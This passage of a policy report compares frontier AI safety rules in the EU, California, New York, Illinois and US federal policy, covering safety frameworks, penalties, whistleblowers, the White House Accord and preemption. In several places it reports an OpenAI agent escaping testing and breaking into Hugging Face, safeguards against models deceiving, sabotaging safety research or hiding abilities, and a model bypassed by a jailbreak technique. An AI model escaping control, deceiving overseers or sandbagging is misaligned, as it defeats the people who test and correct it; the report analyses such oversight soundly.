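Companies complain about the amount of work and the uncertainty. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's instructions on compliance and audit structures may conflict with how companies already divide responsibilities. A developer with an established safety team may have to reorganise it without making its models any safer.

The Commission replies that signing is less burdensome than not signing, because a company outside the Code must work out its own way to prove compliance. It has also set up a task force where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the group includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and first met in January 2026. The Commission's answer on burden is reasonable, particularly since the Code's most demanding chapter affects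 only companies that can afford to train the largest models.

The argument that the Code provides legal certainty is less convincing. Under the Code's own text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be found to have broken the Act. The dispute over testing has also left companies unsure when some of their duties begin, and only the EU's courts could settle that.

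Civil-society groups and some members of the European Parliament consider the Code too weak. IAPP reports that a group of legislators, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, accused the Commission of allowing late changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risk. The final text requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* welcomes the requirement for independent evaluation but warns of possible loopholes. The exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator could be one, because the company judges who is qualified.

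Critics of the Commission's enforcement want it to do more than ask questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell called for evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

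Virkkunen answers that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations can follow. Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court, so the absence of fines by December is weak evidence about the Commission's resolve. The concern about verification is more serious. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in May 2026 the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model and depended on the company's goodwill. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access, but it also needs somewhere safe to run a dangerous model and people who know how to test it.

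The Commission is building secure test environments, according to etailment, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, who specialises in the verification and control of AI systems. Staffing may take longer to fix. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

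## What do the US state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have made safety frameworks a legal requirement for the largest frontier developers. Each developer must publish a framework and follow it, but can decide how much risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois copied most of its text, and their laws begin to take effect on 1 January 2027.

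### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 deals only with very severe harm. In the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

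- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out many common complaints about AI. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice poses no catastrophic risk under the law, because the harm is spread over many incidents and bad advice is not on the list. Investors' losses from a falling share price do not count as property damage. The law also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook.

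The duty to manage a risk applies before the harm occurs. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so without human direction. A developer that could foresee a similar cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage would have to manage that risk under its framework, even if no attack had yet caused close to that much.

### Documents for the public and for the state

A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes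 a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report requires little: the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. A company can include all of this in the system card it publishes with the model.

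Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public cannot obtain them, but they give the state some information about the period before a model's release. The law sets no standard for how thorough the assessments must be.

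Companies may black out parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also be truthful about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or a chief executive's remark in an interview. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

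The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

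If a safety researcher is fired after making a report, she has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She can recover her legal fees if she wins. An engineer with no responsibility for safety risks doesn't have these protections, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of legal violations.

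### A duty to follow one's own rules

SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote. For example, suppose two companies each have a model that raises novices' success at a biological test task by 20 percentage points. One company's framework forbids release above 10 points, and the other's forbids it above 30. If both release their models, only the first breaks the law, although the measured danger is the same. The company with the stricter framework therefore takes the greater legal risk.

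A company can reduce that risk by weakening the commitments in its framework, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic made this kind of change in February 2026, when it dropped its pause pledge and publicly explained why. Companies have 30 days after a change to publish it, so a company could release a model under a revised framework before the public has seen the revisions.

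Large developers can face penalties for four kinds of failure:

- not publishing or sending a required document
- making a prohibited false statement
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not complying with their own framework

The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that releases a frontier model without a transparency report has broken the law, but this section does not let the state fine it.

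The first public dispute over a framework began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its framework required at that risk level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

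OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

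A court would have to decide whether a company can wait until an unclear promise becomes inconvenient before settling what it means. If companies can do this, their duty to comply is weak. Even if they cannot, they have a reason to keep the noncommittal wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one.

The duty to comply may also depend on which document counts as the framework. Zhu found that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose rule on updates follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. Anthropic's February revision moved its security-audit commitments into that document, and its published account did not connect the two. If only the compliance document is the framework under SB 53, a company could break a promise in its better-known safety policy without violating the duty to comply. The ban on misleading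 statements would still apply to both documents.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that was stricter than California's law. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the attorney general could also have read the unredacted safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to changes, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026.

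Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. None of the three laws lets a state block a release because it considers the model too dangerous.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | Same two documents | Same two documents, with machine-readable summaries; audit findings |
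| Filed with the state | Summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a disclosure statement every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
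| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

California and New York word their framework duties slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the duties as identical. California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York's amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could therefore challenge a vague framework that California would have to accept.

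New York's new regulatory office can also expand the rules by requiring further reports and publications, for example about what happened after a critical incident. The state's requirements could therefore become stricter without another vote in the legislature. The California and Illinois acts grant no comparable general power.

From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is privately held. Developers also share the regulator's costs. Neither act makes the filing depend on the model's safety, although the requirement resembles a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

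The Illinois act closely follows California's whistleblower rules but omits their means of enforcement. It does not shift the burden of proof to the company, provide for legal fees, set a civil penalty for retaliation, or create a private right to sue. An employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on other laws, mainly the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

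Illinois's staggered dates should make little difference at first, because the companies its law covers will generally already need a framework under California law. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models across the country.

### What a violation would cost

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is:

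$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005%

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty per violation, in about 26 minutes. It would take in $3 million, the penalty for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, in about 79 minutes. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue. The EU could fine the $20 billion company up to $600 million, which equals California's maximum penalty for 600 separate violations.

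The total fine depends on the number of violations, but SB 53 does not define what counts as one. If a company releases a model without ten promised safeguards, a court might count one violation, ten, or one for each day the model stays available. The evidence and publicity from a lawsuit could also hurt a company more than the penalty. But if delaying a release would cost more than $1 million, the fine for one violation would not by itself give the company much financial reason to keep its promise.

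### Utah's failed bill

Republicans have also sponsored frontier AI legislation. Utah's HB 286, by state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same compute and revenue thresholds as the three enacted laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for chatbots that minors could foreseeably access and that had at least a million monthly users. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

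The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, although the timing alone does not prove it. Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, defeating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%.

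### California turns to older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that his office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over nonconsensual sexual images produced by its Grok chatbot.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a much larger case. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

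The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

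Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum is 400 times as much, but the older laws allow remedies that its penalty section lacks. Bonta wants a court to order secure test environments and monitoring systems. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

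California also has a financial stake in the industry it regulates. The L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit suggests that this stake has not stopped the attorney general from acting, at least after a widely reported incident.

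### Do transparency duties change what developers do?

SB 53's own findings support the view that the law mostly confirms existing practice. They state that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law asks companies to adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

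Zhu's study allows a rough comparison of framework revisions before and after the law took effect. In three revisions completed before 2026, the company's own account did not clearly identify 60% of material changes (92 of 153). In five later revisions, the share was 67% (160 of 239). It is still 67% without Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened, removed or relocated them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%.

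There are too few revisions to tell what effect the law had, but these figures give no sign that companies became clearer about their changes. One reason may be that SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks but not to list the changes.

Even so, the law does more than require developers to publish familiar documents. A large developer can no longer withdraw its framework altogether, and a new competitor must write one once it passes the thresholds. The state also receives information about internal use that companies previously had no general duty to share. Safety staff are better protected if they report that a company's public account is false, which matters because outsiders can rarely check such an account.

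These changes are most likely to affect conduct when someone inside the company is willing to speak up and the attorney general is willing to sue. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, which will give the first official indication of whether employees use the new channel. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by August 2026 it wanted the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

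## What does the US federal government do without a statute?

No federal statute specifically regulates frontier developers. General laws on consumer protection, computer crime and exports apply to them, but none requires a company to test a model for catastrophic risks or publish a safety framework. The executive branch therefore relies mostly on plans, agreements and joint declarations, and developers can decline to take part.

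The Trump administration set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which lists more than 90 actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most are instructions to agencies, and many aim to remove obstacles for AI companies. The White House also recommended that NIST's testing centre work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It was firmer about purchasing, stating that the government should buy only from developers whose language models are free from "top-down ideological bias".

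### NIST's testing centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but it continued testing models.

The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, which stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov. The order does not require agencies to alter existing contracts or regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), so the new name alone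 should not affect the centre's agreements. The order also called for a draft legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. If Congress adopted such a definition, that could change which systems existing federal AI laws cover.

The centre focuses on national security risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, and on whether a model's safeguards resist attack. In December 2024 it published the results of a test of OpenAI's o1 model, which it and its British counterpart had run before the model's release. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model tested solved 35%. Officials can use such results to see how quickly a capability is growing, but the centre does not approve or reject releases.

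The centre's work can still improve a product. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a web browser for the user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. Voluntary cooperation was easy in this case because the fix was quick and OpenAI had its own reasons to want it. A finding that called for a delay of several months would better test how far developers will follow the government's advice.

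The centre can test a model with published weights without the developer's consent. In September 2025 it reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. But the most capable American models are mostly closed, so the centre depends on the companies for access before release.

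NIST has also started a broader testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. It grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers cannot see the test questions in advance, so a high score is less likely to mean that the model has memorised the answers.

### The order on previews of powerful models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, compared with up to 90 in the earlier draft.

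The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. The government develops classified benchmarks that measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is training is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
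3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release, although some news reports describe them as the last 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give its trusted partners a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, government access could start on 30 January, two months before the public launch. It could also start on 28 February, because the order sets a maximum and no minimum.

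Unlike the compute thresholds in state law, this test could cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it is good enough at hacking, and could exclude a larger model with weak cyber skills. The order sets no similar benchmark for biological or chemical weapons capabilities, which CAISI can test only under its separate agreements.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. A developer can skip the preview or release a model that worries the NSA without violating the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds significant institutions despite being voluntary. If Congress later made reviews compulsory, the NSA would already have benchmarks and staff who had used them.

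### A testing framework that the public cannot read

Officials had 60 days to turn this outline into a detailed framework, and they finished on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House presented it to companies the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting.

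Reports differ on how much the leading companies already knew about the framework. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both accounts could be right if the companies saw an early draft but not the final version. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

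The criteria for which models are covered are especially closely held. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish information just because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished and that developers did not have to disclose their test results or even whether they took part. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. OpenAI is a known participant because it submitted GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, but there is no public list of the others.

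### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September is public and only one page long. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, were not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, in which each company commits to:

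- use internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
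- designate an independent committee of the board to receive the reports of these teams and auditors and ensure that the company acts on them

The first commitment clearly covers training as well as release, unlike most of the EU's model rules. It also addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The arrangement resembles the three lines of defence in the Berkeley profile, with the board committee above them.

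The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord contains no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops, but they set no date.

The external audit could be the strongest part of the Accord, since SB 53 does not require one, but its value depends on details the Accord leaves open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single testing method. One company could hire a firm that reads its policies and interviews managers, a competitor could hire one that tries to break out of its test environments, and both could say they had been audited. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to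 show the findings to the public or the government.

The companies promised to meet regularly and set common standards. This could solve the problem, but it creates a legal risk because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the Accord gives the companies no immunity from such claims.

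### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

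The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the Accord. Michael would build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

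Stan also reports that the task force's leaders warned they would not accept late incident reports, weak remedies or attempts to avoid blame. The task force cannot fine a company that ignores this warning, but Ferguson's agency can investigate it.

On 3 December, officials met the Accord's signatories and agreed on dates for implementing it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

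The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. An early start could help if auditors influence the standards, but a first audit completed in January would have little to measure against. All the dates were still ahead in early December, so the Accord had not yet produced a public audit.

### Powers that do bind

The FTC can act against a developer without its consent. Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in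 the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

A practice is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. A company that tells customers its tests are securely isolated when it knows they are not could face a deception claim. The Accord may increase this risk, because the FTC could compare each signatory's conduct with the public promises it made by signing.

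The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules. Instead, it obtains an order and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so a settlement could impose a stricter audit than the Accord does. However, the law protects consumers, so it is hard to apply to a model that might help someone build a weapon but has not yet misled or injured anybody.

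Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He is also a vice chair of the task force asking the same companies to cooperate. This lets him pressure a company that breaks its promises, but a company may hesitate to report a problem candidly to a group that includes the head of the agency investigating it.

The government also puts pressure on developers through its purchasing. Under a July 2025 executive order, agencies' contracts for language models must require truthful and politically neutral answers. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its product. The terms bind only companies that sell to the government, and they do not address catastrophic risk.

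The federal government can also use its purchasing power against limits that a developer sets on the use of its models. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban in March.

Export controls restrict where companies can send advanced AI chips. Lau and colleagues report that a Commerce Department rule of 16 November also addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips abroad.

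Criminal law also covers some misuse. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so it is easier to apply to a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers than to a developer whose agent escapes from a test.

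### Advantages and costs of acting without Congress

Speed is the clearest advantage of acting without a statute. The administration took 60 days to go from an executive order to a testing framework, while the EU needed more than five years to get from its first proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Officials can also revise a benchmark as soon as it becomes too easy for models, which can happen within months in cybersecurity.

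The government also has knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no private company can match the government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise on weapons. The argument is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in a single federal system. For example, a company may be able to test whether its model finds a flaw in a power station's software, but the NSA is better placed to know whether hostile states already know about that flaw.

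This work requires some secrecy, because published benchmarks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That does not justify withholding the whole framework, since the government could publish the procedure, timetable, confidentiality rules and participants' names without revealing the test questions. Smaller laboratories have the most reason to complain, because a company that was not briefed must decide whether to join without seeing the rules. The public is even worse off. Zhu found unannounced changes in companies' safety frameworks by comparing published versions, but nobody outside the process can do this with the federal framework.

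Previews depend on the developer's consent, which is a more basic weakness. A developer has most reason to refuse a preview when it expects a bad result or fears that a competitor will release first. Leading companies have reasons to cooperate, including government contracts, good relations with the task force and the hope of avoiding stricter laws. These reasons are weaker for a company that sells nothing to the government, and no agency can order it to hand over an unreleased model simply because the model might be dangerous.

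Policy can also change quickly. According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, President Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025 ended its testing and reporting requirements. The preview period in Trump's own order shrank by two-thirds between the May draft and the June order. Binding measures can be undone too. The Action Plan called for the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that had offered a tool for generating customer reviews. California's reporting duties are harder to undo, because they remain until the state legislature repeals them, a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

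## Will a federal law override the state laws?

No federal statute overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a president cannot cancel them by executive order. Congress could override them, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and its extent depends mainly on how Congress words the statute.

### Express, conflict and floor preemption

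Suppose a state requires frontier developers to undergo annual audits, as Illinois will from 2028, and Congress then passes a frontier AI law that requires none.

Under express preemption, the federal statute lists what states may not regulate. If it bars states from requiring audits of AI developers, states can no longer enforce their audit requirements, and developers have no audit duty unless federal law imposes one.

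Conflict preemption can apply even if the federal statute does not mention state law. A court considers whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A developer can obey both laws by having the audit, so the state's rule would probably survive. The developer's best argument would be that Congress considered audits and deliberately left them out.

Under floor preemption, the federal statute sets a minimum and states may go further. A state audit rule that is stricter than the federal one therefore remains in force. If the federal law required yearly audits and a state required one every three years, developers would have to follow the federal schedule.

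### Attempts since 2025

Congress first considered express preemption without federal rules to replace the state laws. A provision in the 2025 tax and spending bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems. The Senate removed it in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

President Trump turned to the courts and federal funding with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denies some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous". It binds federal agencies but does not cancel any state law. To defeat a state law, the task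 force must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The threat of losing funding could influence a legislature without any ruling.

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but has no legal force.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would rely on conflict preemption, treating a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only give the agency's interpretation, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

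The dispute over Colorado's law came closest to a court test. The 2024 act dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices and, according to EPIC, removes important safety and testing requirements. Colorado may have retreated partly because of the suits, but it had already postponed the law in 2025. A ruling on discrimination rules might have revealed little about SB 53 anyway.

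### The June draft and the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have published two proposals that press accounts often confuse. The first is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from early June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's freeze on state laws "specifically" regulating AI development. In a Q&A, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explained that the draft would move the main protections of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. The draft would also displace other state laws on model development, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

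Opposition to the preemption clause came quickly. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove it. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that they were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that the clause would make it do more harm than good.

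The second proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the two representatives introduced on 23 July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that the Act turns one part of the June draft into a bill. Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no end date. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan's office credited the advocacy group Public Knowledge with helping to improve the text after criticising the draft.

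Later reports still confuse the two. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia as criticising a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act", but that provision is in the June draft. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June. The table also includes an outline of a revised bill that Trahan released on 19 November.

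| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan's outline (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Bill before two House committees | Outline; bill text not yet public |
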